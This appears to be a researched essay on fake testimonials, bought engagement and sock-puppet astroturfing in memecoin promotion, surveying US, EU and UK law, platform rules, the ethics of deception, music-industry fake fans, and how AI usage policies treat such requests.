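In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule on fake reviews and testimonials, and courts can fine people who knowingly break it. A testimonial is an advertising message that readers are likely to take for a customer's own opinion or experience. The text attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) forbids a business, including an individual who sells products, from creating a testimonial that misrepresents whether its author exists, whether the author used the product, or what happened when they did.

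This rule is the closest American law comes to a direct ban on commercial sock puppets. If a creator posts "bought this morning, best community I've found" as an invented customer, both the customer and the purchase are fake. The rule also requires a company's officers and managers to disclose their role when they write testimonials under their own names, unless readers already know it.

FTC staff explain in their guidance that the rule covers false accounts of an experience, not insincere opinions. A real person who takes money to say they love a token they find ridiculous doesn't break this part of the rule. The rule also doesn't generally require influencers to disclose payments. However, the staff note that both the influencer and the brand could still violate the FTC Act.

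The rule doesn't ban AI-generated avatars in themselves. Promoters can use a clearly fictional cartoon dog to advertise a token, but not a generated "customer" who describes buying it.

At the end of 2025, the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each of 50 fake testimonials as a separate violation, the maximum total would be about $2.65 million. Buyers can't sue under the rule themselves, so enforcement depends on the government bringing cases.

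So far the known cases concern other products. *Consumer Basics*, a guide from Truth in Advertising, mentions an April 2026 complaint against TruHeight, which sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports a May 2026 complaint against Premium Home Service. A memecoin creator is selling something to the public, and the FTC has treated crypto services as consumer products before, though the creator could argue that a token isn't a product anyone "uses".

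The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also forbids traders to pose as consumers or submit false endorsements, and the UK has similar bans. These laws apply to people acting in the course of business. A creator who regularly launches tokens for profit would probably be covered, but a teenager who launches one as a joke might not be.

### Bought followers and engagement

The FTC's 2024 rule bans selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, likes, reposts and comments generated by bots, hijacked accounts or accounts for people who don't exist. A buyer is liable only if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and if the indicators materially misrepresented the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose.

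A project that pays for 10,000 bot followers to attract investors breaks the rule. Hiring an influencer to ask real people to follow the project is allowed under the rule, because each person chooses to follow. If a marketing firm promises real followers and secretly delivers bots, the project isn't liable unless something should have made it suspicious, such as 10,000 followers arriving overnight for €20.

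Paid human raiders are harder to classify. They are real people with their own accounts, but fake indicators also include any that "do not reflect a real individual's" activities, opinions or experiences. A raider paid to like 300 posts a day has performed the activity but may not hold the opinion the likes express. No published crypto case settles whether such likes count as fake indicators.

The FTC acted against fake engagement before it had this rule. *Bad Influence* (Wilner, Hannah and Esquenet, 2020) describes the agency's complaint against Devumi, a company that sold fake followers, subscribers, views and likes. It also covers Sunday Riley, a skincare brand whose staff, the FTC alleged, had reviewed its products under false identities. Sunday Riley settled without paying anything, which two of the five commissioners criticised as too weak. The new rule was partly a response to that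 problem.

### Market manipulation

Promoters can also break the law by distorting a token's price. In the United States, this is true even if the token isn't a security. In its 2026 interpretation, the SEC notes that almost any non-security token could be a commodity, and the CFTC can act against fraud and manipulation in commodity sales. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule forbids intentionally or recklessly using deceptive schemes or making false or misleadingly incomplete statements of material fact.

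In March 2021 the CFTC sued the antivirus pioneer John McAfee and his associate Jimmy Watson under these powers. It alleged that they had secretly bought coins, including Dogecoin, praised them to McAfee's large Twitter audience as long-term investments, and sold when prices jumped, making more than $2 million. McAfee died in a Spanish prison that June, and Watson settled the following year for more than $290,000.

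This CFTC case is the most useful American precedent for memecoin hype because the alleged deception consisted of ordinary promotional tweets and the case didn't depend on securities law. But the CFTC doesn't supervise everyday token trading as the SEC supervises stock markets, and it mostly acts after harm has occurred.

The CLARITY Act would create a federal framework for crypto markets and settle how the SEC and CFTC divide the work, but it isn't law. The House passed the bill by 294 to 134 in July 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026). On 15 September 2026 it failed a procedural vote in the Senate by 49 to 50, when it needed 60 votes.

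The agencies are now writing interim rules under their existing powers. The CFTC is working on rules for markets where people trade crypto with borrowed money, according to *The CLARITY Act Stalls in the Senate* (Ullman and Wastler, 2026). A normal memecoin purchase uses the buyer's own money, so these rules would probably do little for buyers on a bonding curve. State laws generally still apply.

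The European Union has manipulation rules specifically for crypto in its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since 30 December 2024. Article 91 forbids trades or other behaviour that give false or misleading signals about a token's supply, demand or price. It also forbids the spreading of false or misleading information, including rumours, by anyone who knew or should have known that it was false or misleading.

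The same article deals with influencers who praise tokens they own. A person commits market manipulation if they

- have already taken a position in the token,
- use their access to traditional or electronic media to voice an opinion about it,
- profit from the opinion's effect on the price, and
- haven't properly disclosed the conflict of interest at the same time.

An influencer who praises a token and then sells into the resulting rise must have told the audience about the holding, even if the praise was sincere. National authorities must be able to fine individuals at least €5 million for market manipulation.

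Section 17(b) and this part of MiCA apply to different people. An influencer who takes a flat fee from an issuer and owns no tokens can break section 17(b), but the MiCA provision doesn't apply because they hold no position. The MiCA provision does cover an influencer who buys tokens with their own money, praises them and then sells, without any payment from the issuer.

MiCA's manipulation rules cover only tokens that trade on a crypto trading platform within the regulation's scope, or whose backers have applied to list them on one. A memecoin that exists only on its bonding curve is probably not covered, and neither are most launches, since few tokens graduate from the curve. If a token later reaches a European exchange, the rules apply to everyone who promotes it, including people outside the EU.

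Britain is taking a similar approach, but more slowly. Its full crypto regime is due to start on 25 October 2027. It will forbid insider dealing and market manipulation in tokens listed on authorised UK platforms, and require firms to be authorised for activities such as running an exchange. Until then, UK authorities must rely mainly on the promotion rules, consumer law and general fraud law.

### What X, Telegram and Discord forbid

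Platforms can act on much less evidence than a court needs. They don't have to show that anyone lost money, and they can see login records that outsiders can't.

| | Several accounts | Automation | Coordinated engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Allowed for distinct purposes, but not to boost one another | Allowed within limits; AI reply bots need X's approval | Artificial amplification banned, even by people with one account each |
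| Telegram | Allowed | Official bots allowed; spam and software that fakes subscriber or view counts banned | No general ban, but spam and scams forbidden |
| Discord | Allowed | Official bots allowed; software may not run an ordinary user's account | Spam and artificial inflation of server membership banned |

X has the strictest rules on fake crowds. It lets people use pseudonyms, run fan accounts and coordinate to support a cause, but it forbids them to organise or pay for artificial engagement. It has also banned apps that reward users for posting. A raid by sincere token owners falls somewhere between what X allows and what it forbids. X probably allows a group to openly ask members to share an announcement, but not to demand 20 replies from each member in exchange for prizes.

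An organiser who calls a raid on X in a Telegram group may be complying with Telegram's rules, even though the raiders break X's rules by carrying it out. X can suspend the raiders, but it can't close the Telegram group.

Discord bans automated user accounts but allows labelled bots, such as one that welcomes newcomers. Running the same software through an ordinary account called "Katie" that chats about how much she has earned breaks the rules, whatever the messages say.

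The enforcement figures that platforms publish are large but hard to interpret. X reported suspending about 464 million accounts for manipulation and spam in the first half of 2024 and about 335 million in the second. Telegram reported removing more than 15 million groups and channels in 2024 for all kinds of violations. Discord disabled about 10.7 million accounts for spam in the first quarter of 2023.

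None of these companies reports crypto promotion separately, and a single spammer who opens a million accounts adds a million to the total. The figures also leave out the accounts that the platforms missed. The NATO centre's purchase of fake engagement tells us more about those missed accounts, because the researchers knew which accounts were fake and could check how many stayed online.

### One influencer post and 50 comments

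Suppose the creator of a memecoin that comes with no promises pays an influencer $5,000 to write "I love this dog, and the community is unreal" on X. The influencer doesn't mention the payment and owns none of the tokens. The creator also opens 50 X accounts and uses each to reply to the launch announcement as a different happy buyer. People in the US, the EU and the UK can see all the posts.

| Rule | The influencer's post | The 50 comments |
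|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Not covered | Not covered |
| FTC Act | Broken | Broken |
| FTC's 2024 rule | Probably not broken | Probably broken |
| US wire fraud | Hard to prove from silence | Strong case if the creator meant to cheat buyers |
| CFTC anti-fraud rule | Arguable | Probably broken |
| MiCA, token not listed in the EU | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| MiCA, token listed in the EU | Opinion provision not broken | Probably broken |
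| EU consumer law | Probably broken | Probably broken |
| UK promotion rules | Broken | Probably broken |
| X's rules | Broken, because paid posts need a label | Broken |

Rules almost everywhere treat the fake comments more harshly than the influencer's posts because the buyers in the comments are invented, while the influencer is a real person who may like the coin. The UK is the main exception. Its promotion rules treat both mainly as unapproved advertising, so the number of people behind the posts matters less.

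If the creator had published a detailed plan to build a profitable game, the token sale could be an investment contract. If it were, the influencer would have to disclose the $5,000 under section 17(b), and the SEC could also treat the 50 comments as securities fraud.

If the influencer took payment in a listed token and sold it after the post, MiCA's opinion provision would apply. A label reading only "ad" might satisfy the FTC and X, but the influencer would also have to disclose their holding under MiCA and the amount received under section 17(b), and would still need approval in the UK.

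X's rules would no longer apply if the comments moved to the project's own Telegram group. Telegram might remove them as spam or a scam, but running 50 accounts doesn't in itself break its rules. On Discord, whether the accounts break the rules could depend on whether software operated them. The FTC Act and the wire fraud statute would apply equally on all three platforms.

Having a language model write the comments would change almost nothing in the table, because the false claims would still be the creator's. If the 50 invented buyers were instead real people who had bought the token, described their own experience and disclosed any reward, the case for fraud or fake testimonials would largely disappear. The creator might still need an authorised firm's approval in the UK for organising the campaign.

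## When organised promotion becomes deception

A promoter can deceive buyers without writing a false sentence. If one person who really loves the dog posts "love this dog" from 50 accounts, every post is sincere, but a reader who concludes that 50 people feel this way is wrong. How much the promoter is to blame for that depends on what the promoter knows and intends, and on what we can fairly expect readers to work out.

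### Lying, deceiving and manipulating

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. "I just bought 5 SOL of this", posted in the name of an invented buyer, meets all four. "Love this dog" isn't a lie if the writer means it, and a like or a repost arguably isn't a statement at all.

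Deceiving is broader than lying. On the traditional definition, it means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, which illustrates what philosophers call paltering, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, without mentioning that she went out with him last night.

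People can also deceive someone without speaking to them. For example, a creator might use two accounts to stage a conversation in a Telegram group about how helpful the team is, intending newcomers to read it. People who know that the police are tapping their phone can mislead the police in the same way.

"Deceive" also implies success, as "persuade" does. A promoter whose fake accounts fool nobody has only tried to deceive, though the attempt is still blameworthy.

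Manipulation is harder to define than deception, and *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* treats its nature as an open question. On one common view, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. This can happen without any false belief, for example when a creator truthfully announces that the price doubled in the last minute, hoping that readers will panic and buy. A fake crowd is usually manipulative as well as deceptive, but the deception is enough reason to object to it.

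### The argument

1. When several apparently separate people praise a token, readers take the posts to express several separate judgements.
2. The organiser knows that the posts don't express separate judgements.
3. The organiser intends readers to rely on the appearance that they do.
4. So the organiser tries to deceive readers, and succeeds with any reader who believes in the separate judgements.

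The first three steps match the parts of the definition: a false belief, someone who knows it is false, and an intention to cause that belief. None of them depends on whether the token is any good or whether the posts are true.

In *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, Harris (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about "fake persons", his term for bots and paid propagandists who post under invented human identities. If hundreds of such accounts share a politician's photo with the caption "X for President", the caption is neither true nor false, but people who see it everywhere will overestimate X's support. Harris excludes pseudonyms not presented as real names, so his argument doesn't condemn ordinary crypto anonymity.

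### Astroturfing as a moral idea

Faking popular support is usually called astroturfing. In 1985 the Texan senator Lloyd Bentsen received many letters opposing a higher tax on alcohol, and supposedly remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, point out that the story leaves open who produced the letters. The drinks lobby could have written and posted them itself, paid other people to do so, or drafted letters that real citizens then signed. The last of these would be much less deceptive.

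Alloing and colleagues found 2,120 scholarly articles that mentioned astroturfing in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Only 41 had the term in the title and dealt exclusively with it, and their definitions varied widely. To clarify the term, the researchers ask whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the supporters are who they seem to be.

A campaign can have real supporters and still hide who runs it. Friends of Glass presents itself as a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers. Its supporters are real people who don't know whom they are helping. A memecoin's "fan-run" community would be similar if the token's creator secretly ran it. In 2014, Bell Canada concealed both its own role and who the reviewers were when it encouraged employees to post favourable reviews of its apps as if they were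 ordinary customers.

The researchers' third case is less convincing. They class a set of tweets, supposedly by Amazon employees who opposed a union, as having an open sponsor and inauthentic supporters, because readers could easily identify Amazon. But readers could guess that Amazon benefited from the tweets without knowing who wrote them. If Amazon produced the messages and presented them as its workers' own, it concealed its authorship.

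The researchers count paid supporters as inauthentic, along with false accounts, but payment is deceptive only if readers don't know about it. Their claim that astroturfed messages can contain verified information is more convincing. *Digital Parrhesia as a Counterweight to Astroturfing* (2013) likewise accepts that the content may be true and even compelling, so a fact-checker could approve every post in a dishonest campaign.

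### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose a token's announcement gets 50 friendly replies. In the starting case, they come from a fan club of 50 token owners answering a public call to reply. Each member uses one account, writes their own words, receives no money, and says in their profile that they own the token. Each of the other rows in the table changes this case slightly.

| Who writes the replies | What changes | What a reader may wrongly believe | Deceptive? |
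|---|---|---|---|
| A fan club | Nothing | That the replies were spontaneous | Not if the call is easy to find |
| Fans with a script | The organiser supplies the words | That each fan thought of their own reasons | Only if the organiser disguises the script |
| Paid fans who disclose | They receive money and say so | Very little | No |
| Paid fans who don't disclose | They leave out the label | That nobody paid for the praise | Yes |
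| One fan with 50 accounts | One unpaid person replaces 50 | That 50 people hold the opinion | Yes |

Scripted posts are the least clear case. If 50 people paste the same sentence, readers can see that somebody supplied it, as with a petition. But if the organiser hands out 50 different versions full of invented personal details, the variety serves only to hide their common source. Some of those details, such as "my sister told me about this one", will probably also be lies.

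The two paid groups could be the same people, paid the same fee to post the same words, and differ only in whether they label their replies as advertisements. The deception therefore comes from concealing the payment, not from the payment itself. But a label on a reply doesn't help someone who sees only that a post has 50 replies. A platform could fix this by leaving labelled advertisements out of the reply count.

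One person posting from 50 accounts is in one way worse than 50 people who hide a payment, because it misleads readers about how many people are posting. But if that person is a sincere fan, their opinion is better evidence than praise from any number of people who would praise anything for money, as in the earlier example of the five comments.

### Are slogans only sales talk?

Puffery is exaggerated praise that no sensible customer takes literally, such as "the best coffee in the world". A defender of comment bots can argue that "to the moon" is also puffery, not testimony about the token. On this view, readers who treat 50 such slogans as 50 considered judgements are at fault for their own mistake, and the first premise fails.

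This might excuse what the posts say, but it doesn't excuse posting them under invented names. Customers discount a café's sign because they can see that the café put it up. If the owner hires 50 people to queue outside, passers-by will overestimate how many people want the coffee, even if nobody in the queue says a word about it. A slogan posted by an invented fan misleads readers about a token's popularity in the same way.

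The objection succeeds in some cases. A labelled bot that posts "to the moon" 50 times is a nuisance, but it doesn't create the false impression of a crowd. People also like and share things they don't agree with, and Harris accepts that philosophers have good reasons not to treat every like as an endorsement. But he also cites experimental evidence that readers often take likes as a sign of credibility. A promoter who buys likes because readers respond this way can't then blame readers for misunderstanding.

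### Are organised fans different from any other campaign?

The second premise, that the organiser knows the judgements aren't separate, is false for the fan club. Each member decided separately to buy the token, likes it, and could have ignored the call. Unions, charities and political parties also ask their supporters to speak up at the same time, and few people consider that lying.

This objection is right about the fan club, and the argument doesn't apply there. It would be a mistake to save the argument by defining "separate" so strictly that friends who talk to each other never count.

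But the comparison with political campaigning is limited, because anyone who sees a march knows that somebody organised it, while a person scrolling past 200 replies may not realise they were organised and may overestimate the supporters' enthusiasm. If a project urges all of its 100,000 owners to reply, 200 replies is a very low turnout, but only readers who know about the request can see that.

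An organiser can largely avoid deception by asking members publicly to promote the token and never asking them to hide that request. Members should also mention that they own the token, because even sincere fans are biased when they have money at stake.

An organiser of real fans may be unsure how independently they think. Someone who writes all the posts for 50 accounts can't claim the same uncertainty, because they know the posts come from one person.

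### Is the hype the product?

A more cynical defence is to deny the third premise. On this view, memecoin buyers aren't relying on anyone's judgement of the token, because there is nothing to judge. They are gambling on attention, which the promoter supplies. Wrestling fans happily pay to watch fights with scripted endings, so there would be nothing wrong with traders paying for scripted excitement.

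A trader who buys a token as a bet on attention still wants to know how much attention it is getting. If attention is the product, a fake crowd misrepresents what the trader is buying. A trader who finds out that the other fans don't exist has lost the reason for buying, whereas a wrestling fan who finds out that the match was scripted has still been entertained.

Some traders know that the crowd is fake and buy in the hope that others don't, but their willingness to take part doesn't show that the scheme has no victims.

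A promoter who only wanted to coordinate traders wouldn't need 50 invented names. The burst of comments would fool no one if every trader treated it as a signal to race to buy first, but a signed message from the creator saying "go" would work just as well.

Promoters' omissions are also evidence of their intent. In a Michigan Public (2026) report on music marketing, someone says people in the business understand that "if you do disclose it, it'll hurt the performance of the content". If audiences cared only about the entertainment, a label would do little harm. An organiser who hides a payment because readers would respond differently if they knew about it is relying on them not to know.

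Fake posts aimed only at the software that picks trending tokens can still deceive people, because promoters feed it false activity to reach those who read the trending list. This holds even though the software itself has no beliefs to falsify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone who types false answers into a cash machine can be lying to the bank through the machine.

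### Does everyone know?

The most common defence is that everyone in memecoins knows the hype is staged. If so, nobody forms a false belief, and the promotion is not deceptive even if the promoter posted from 50 accounts.

Philosophers have discussed a similar defence of lying. Thomas Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay. Each knows the other does this, and each knows the other knows, so neither is deceived. Carson argues that neither is guaranteeing the truth of what they say, so neither is lying. Roy Sorensen disagrees because he thinks a falsehood can be a bald-faced lie even when everyone sees through it.

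For memecoins to be like this, the staging would have to be common knowledge, meaning that every trader knows about it, knows that the others know, knows that the others know that they know, and so on. The second step matters financially because a trader who spots the fake comments but thinks other readers believe them may buy in the hope of selling to those readers. If the others have spotted the fakes too, the trader has overestimated demand, even though nobody believed the comments.

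Traders would also have to know about the particular posts in front of them. Harris partly supports the "everyone knows" defence when he says that ordinary people's flattering versions of themselves online do fairly little harm, because we are used to them and know roughly how to read them. But he adds that people do this to different degrees and for different reasons, which makes it harder to correct for.

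For example, suppose two tokens show 60 comments each. If 30 of the comments on each token are fake, a trader who knows the average number of fakes can subtract 30 from both and get the number of real comments. If all 60 are fake on one token and none are on the other, the average is still 30, but subtracting it gives the wrong number for both. Knowing the average doesn't help the trader tell which token has 60 real comments and which has none.

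What newcomers know is harder to establish. *The Fake Majority*, a survey study, links media literacy to a more critical response only among people who recognise coordinated manipulation, which suggests that general online experience isn't enough. But the study relies on self-reports from a single point in time and isn't about memecoin buyers.

In March 2026, Jesse Coren and Andrew Spelman, two founders of the marketing agency Chaotic Good Projects, told a Billboard reporter on stage that they used fake fan accounts to promote musicians. The reporter later told the newsletter Can't Get Much Higher that the founders were very happy with the interview on the day it came out. Eliza McLamb, a musician who wrote about the practice in the essay *Fake Fans*, wasn't particularly surprised by it, but many fans were furious, and the agency removed its clients' names from its website.

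The founders seem to have assumed that the public knew what everyone in their trade knew. Crypto insiders could easily make the same mistake, since they talk mostly to each other. A token's price depends on new buyers, who are the least likely to have learned how the hype works.

The defence therefore holds only if everyone knows, but a promoter can profit from just a few people who don't. If 1,000 people see the comments and 980 of them laugh, the other 20 may still buy enough for an early holder to sell at a profit.

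If fake comments fooled nobody, we would expect promoters to stop paying for them eventually. Their continued spending doesn't prove that the comments fool people, because promoters can waste money and some are trying to trigger trading programs that count replies. But it is odd for a promoter to pay for fake comments and then claim that nobody could have believed them.

### Staged enthusiasm for songs

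Chaotic Good sells two services that are easy to confuse. In the first, which Spelman calls "trend simulation", many accounts post videos with a client's song in the background, so that the song seems to be catching on. Gizmodo's *This is what a music industry plant looks like in 2026* (2026) quotes him on finding what works organically and "trying to recreate it at scale inorganically". DW reports that the company runs its accounts across thousands of iPhones.

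The second service is the "narrative campaign", which supplies opinions. In Spelman's example, as soon as an artist has appeared on the television show Saturday Night Live, you post a hundred times that it was the best performance of the year. New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026) quotes Coren's explanation that many people adopt the first comment they see as their own opinion, even before hearing the whole album. (The founders later told the magazine that the television example was hypothetical, and that narrative campaigns consist mostly of advice.)

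Other companies have worked on a larger scale. Joe Lim told the magazine that his company, Floodify, ran 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak and posted about 50,000 videos on a typical day. It once accidentally sent the same video to 7,000 accounts, and all of them got banned.

Ben Klein, whose agency offers some of the same services as Chaotic Good, told the magazine that he saw a huge difference between posting in volume and faking comments to shape opinion, which he called "bullshit". Regulators may draw a similar line. Karten reports in *How music marketing works* that the FTC told Billboard that accounts needn't disclose being paid to use a song.

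Simulating a trend can deceive people, though Klein is right that fake comments are worse because they add false testimony. A viewer who hears the same song under 30 videos may conclude that 30 people chose it, when one agency did. If real, independent people were paid to make the videos, the viewer is right about the number of people but wrong about why they picked the song.

MusicRadar's *If 100 people think your song sucks* reports that defenders of the practice say good music may go unheard without marketing. They have a point, since a person who finds a song through a fake trend can judge it for themselves within three minutes. According to New York Magazine, campaigns fizzle out when real users don't watch or share the clips. Once the deception gets a song heard, its success depends largely on listeners' own taste, although Coren's remark about first comments suggests that taste is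 easier to sway than we like to think.

People can judge a promoted song by listening to it, but a token buyer has no equivalent test. Looking at a token's dog picture won't help them predict whether anyone will buy the token tomorrow. Most of their evidence is the apparent crowd of supporters, which is also most of what they are paying for.

### Does losing money change the kind of wrong?

A listener and a token buyer can be deceived in the same way, when the same sort of planted evidence leads them to believe falsely that many people independently like something. A creator who gave tokens away and used 50 fake fans to attract takers would still have deceived them, even though they would lose nothing. A buyer who sells at a profit was deceived too, and may have passed the loss on to someone else.

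The size of the loss affects how serious the deception is. Someone who wastes three minutes on a dull song has much less to complain about than someone who loses their rent money.

But loss is more than a matter of degree when it is the source of the promoter's profit. A record label earns a little from each stream, and the listener gets a song in return. An early token holder's profit on the bonding curve comes from later buyers' money. A holder who used a fake crowd to attract those buyers has taken their money by deceit, which is a second wrong beyond the deception itself. A fan who buys a $150 concert ticket because of a simulated trend falls between these cases, since the concert takes place and may be very good.

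The music business also shows that payment can corrupt a recommendation even when the audience loses little. In the payola scandal of the late 1950s, record companies secretly paid American radio presenters to play certain songs, and the United States outlawed the practice in 1960. The music manager Chris Anokute, quoted in LatestLY's *Fake TikTok Fans and the History 'unethical' Pop Marketing*, admits to manipulating streams and charts and says the industry calls it marketing. "I'm calling it cheating," he says. Cheating is a good word for it because it draws attention to the harm done to people who competed honestly, which the deception argument leaves out.

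### Harm beyond the buyer

An honest project can lose out even if its team and supporters never see a fake post. A token with 30 real comments looks dead next to one with 300 fake ones. In New York Magazine, Dan Brahmy, who runs the bot-detection company Cyabra, compared the situation to a football league in which every club has secretly bribed a referee, so a club without the money or knowledge to do so has no chance. Once most competitors cheat, the number of fake fans needed to get noticed keeps rising. Lim, speaking as a seller, said that anyone who isn't doing this is "behind".

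This pressure explains why a decent founder might buy fake comments, and it makes the choice more forgivable. But buying them still does harm, because it puts slightly more pressure on the next founder.

This harm would remain even if every trader on a token's page had knowingly agreed to play a game with staged crowds, because honest projects never agreed to compete with those crowds.

Fake crowds also damage shared sources of information. Harris compares fake persons to species that mimic the markings of other animals. Where mimics are common, an observer learns less from the markings, even when the animal is genuine. Careful buyers discount real fans' praise for the same reason. People may also start to dismiss real supporters as bots, especially when those supporters say something unwelcome.

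The people who make the product can lose information too. New York Magazine notes that artists no longer have a reliable way to learn what real audiences want. NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026) reports that the musician James Blake told other artists there is "not a single part of the system that isn't faked". He was presumably exaggerating, but an artist who half believes him will find it hard to take encouragement from a good review. A token's team would have the same trouble telling whether anyone likes what it has made.

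We should treat the highest estimates with some suspicion. Lim thinks 90% of what people see online is disguised advertising, but he made his living from it, and Brahmy's company sells protection against it. Both benefit if people think fakery is widespread. Harris warns that publicity about fake people can make people distrust real ones, and thinks news coverage of Russian trolls in the 2016 American election plausibly did this on a much larger scale than the trolls themselves.

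The "everyone knows" defence is weakened further because awareness reduces one of these harms but increases the other. As more people learn that crowds are often fake, fewer buyers fall for them, but real supporters find it harder to be believed. Even if everyone did know, and invented fans no longer deceived anyone, real fans would have no easy way to show that they exist.

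## Which community-management requests an AI system should accept

Most of the work of running a token's public channels involves no deception, and an AI assistant can help with nearly all of it. The difficult requests are for text that will appear to be written by someone other than the user.

### Ordinary work

An announcement from the project's own account can be as enthusiastic as the team likes, because readers know whose account it is, but its facts must be right. If a user wants the post to say that an outside firm audited the token's code, the assistant can ask which firm, or leave the claim out.

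The same goes for answers to questions. A newcomer who asks how much of the supply the team owns should get the number. An assistant can make the answer friendly, but it shouldn't help write a reply that suggests the team owns none when it owns 30%.

Moderators remove phishing links, insults and repeated messages, and an assistant can draft the rules or sort the reports. But a moderator can also manufacture consensus by deleting dissenting messages, so fair rules allow polite doubts. If a rule removes every mention of the creator's sales, for example, the chat will look unanimous even though real people wrote everything left in it.

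A faithful translation of an honest announcement is as honest as the original, but translating an invented buyer's story into Turkish lets it mislead a new audience. OpenAI reports that the scam operations it banned typically used its models to translate, write messages and create social media posts.

Support bots are useful in a group where people ask the same questions at all hours. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the rules for people who use the company's Claude models, requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. Even when a bot is labelled, a qualified person must meaningfully review any personalised recommendation to buy or sell a digital asset before it reaches the customer. So a bot can explain how a bonding curve sets the price, but it can't tell a particular member to buy more without that review.

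Contest rules are mostly routine too. For a drawing competition, an assistant can set out the prize, the deadline and how the judges will choose. But a prize for whoever posts the most replies under an announcement is payment for engagement, which X forbids. Charging for entry and drawing winners at random is also a problem, because OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit real-money gambling.

### Six requests for enthusiasm

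Suppose a user promoting a dog memecoin asks for one enthusiastic post for their own account. Readers will take it as one person's opinion, which it is, so the assistant should write it. Many people who ask for this will own the token, so a disclosure such as "I hold some" is worth offering. The assistant shouldn't add personal details the user hasn't supplied, such as having bought on the first day.

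Copywriters often give clients several versions of a line, so a request for ten variants to choose from is also normal. A dishonest user could post all ten from different accounts, but the kind of variation requested helps reveal the user's intent. Someone choosing one post will want to compare tones, lengths or jokes. A user who asks for posts by a student, a nurse and a retired trader, each with a story about discovering the token, wants them to look like they came from different people.

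An assistant can write a message kit for volunteers, which usually contains a fact sheet, pictures, links and a few sample posts. Charities hand out similar kits, and the volunteers are real people who will speak for themselves. The assistant can include advice to use their own words and mention that they own the token. If the user asks for sample posts that look unconnected to one another, the assistant should decline that part, because the purpose is to hide that the posts came from a kit. Supporters who receive tokens for posting aren't really volunteers, and the kit should tell them to disclose the reward.

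One account replying to one announcement does not need 50 comments in different voices. People with an innocent use for such a batch can usually explain it. A web designer filling a test page can use comments marked as samples, and a novelist can say what happens in the scene. Someone training a spam filter may need realistic examples. As of July 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers lets them generate otherwise forbidden content solely to train or evaluate their own safety systems. Without such an explanation, the assistant should decline to write the batch and ask what it is for.

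Even one reply written as a satisfied buyer is a problem, because a claim like "Bought yesterday and already glad I did" is false if the buyer doesn't exist. If the user says real customers have written such things, the assistant can help the user ask them for permission to quote them.

The last request is for an AI agent to run several personas. The agent would log in to the accounts, decide what each fake fan says, and answer strangers who think they are talking to a person. It would also have good evidence of the deception, since it could see that one user controls all the accounts. An agent could properly run several accounts for a project, such as its announcement, support and Spanish-language accounts, if each profile named the project and disclosed the automation.

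### What the developers' policies forbid

AI companies have recognised fake grassroots support, or astroturfing, as a misuse of language models since at least 2022. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes a 2022 statement in which OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended rules against harm "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing". Their current policies vary considerably in how detailed they are.

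Anthropic's usage policy is the most detailed of the five in the table below. The version that took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, forbids fake personas and accounts that mislead people about who is speaking or "how widely a view is held". It gives sock puppets, astroturfing and fake reviews as examples, and also forbids building or contributing to tools for such campaigns. A separate Anthropic help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, prohibits agents that produce artificial likes or comments, or that manage multiple accounts to evade detection.

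OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November 2026, forbids in broad terms using the company's services to manipulate or deceive people, including "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", but doesn't mention fake accounts or fake reviews. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is similarly broad and forbids spam, frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions", along with deceptive claims that a human alone created AI-generated content.

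SpaceXSI, formerly called xAI, develops the Grok chatbot. Its policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) lists creating fake accounts as an example of misleading others, and forbids materially misrepresenting identities or endorsements. Microsoft's code of conduct names fake accounts, "automated inauthentic activity" and false advertising.

| Developer | Fake accounts | Fake engagement | Undisclosed promotion | Financial fraud |
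|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named | Named | Concealed sponsorship named, for some audiences | Fraud and scams named |
| OpenAI | Only through the general ban on deceit | Only through the bans on deceit and spam | Only through the general ban on deceit | Fraud and scams named |
| Google | Only through the general ban on deception | Only through the bans on deception and spam | Only through the general ban on deception | Frauds and scams named |
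| SpaceXSI | Named | Misrepresented endorsements and spam named | Not named | Defrauding and scamming named |
| Microsoft | Named | Automated inauthentic activity named | False advertising named, but not hidden payment | Covered by the ban on harmful deception |

Meta has the most direct rule against fake engagement. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, an openly released model, forbids "false online engagement, including fake reviews". This rule is hard to enforce against people who run Llama 3 on their own computers.

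None of the five policies in the table bans token promotion as such, and Anthropic's explicitly says that it doesn't exclude any industry.

### Requests the wording leaves open

All five policies would forbid writing posts from 50 invented buyers for a user who admits wanting to deceive people. They are less clear about a user who asks for posts in 50 different voices and gives no reason. The posts become deceptive only when someone publishes them as the words of 50 real people, so whether the AI should accept the request depends on what the company expects the user to do with them.

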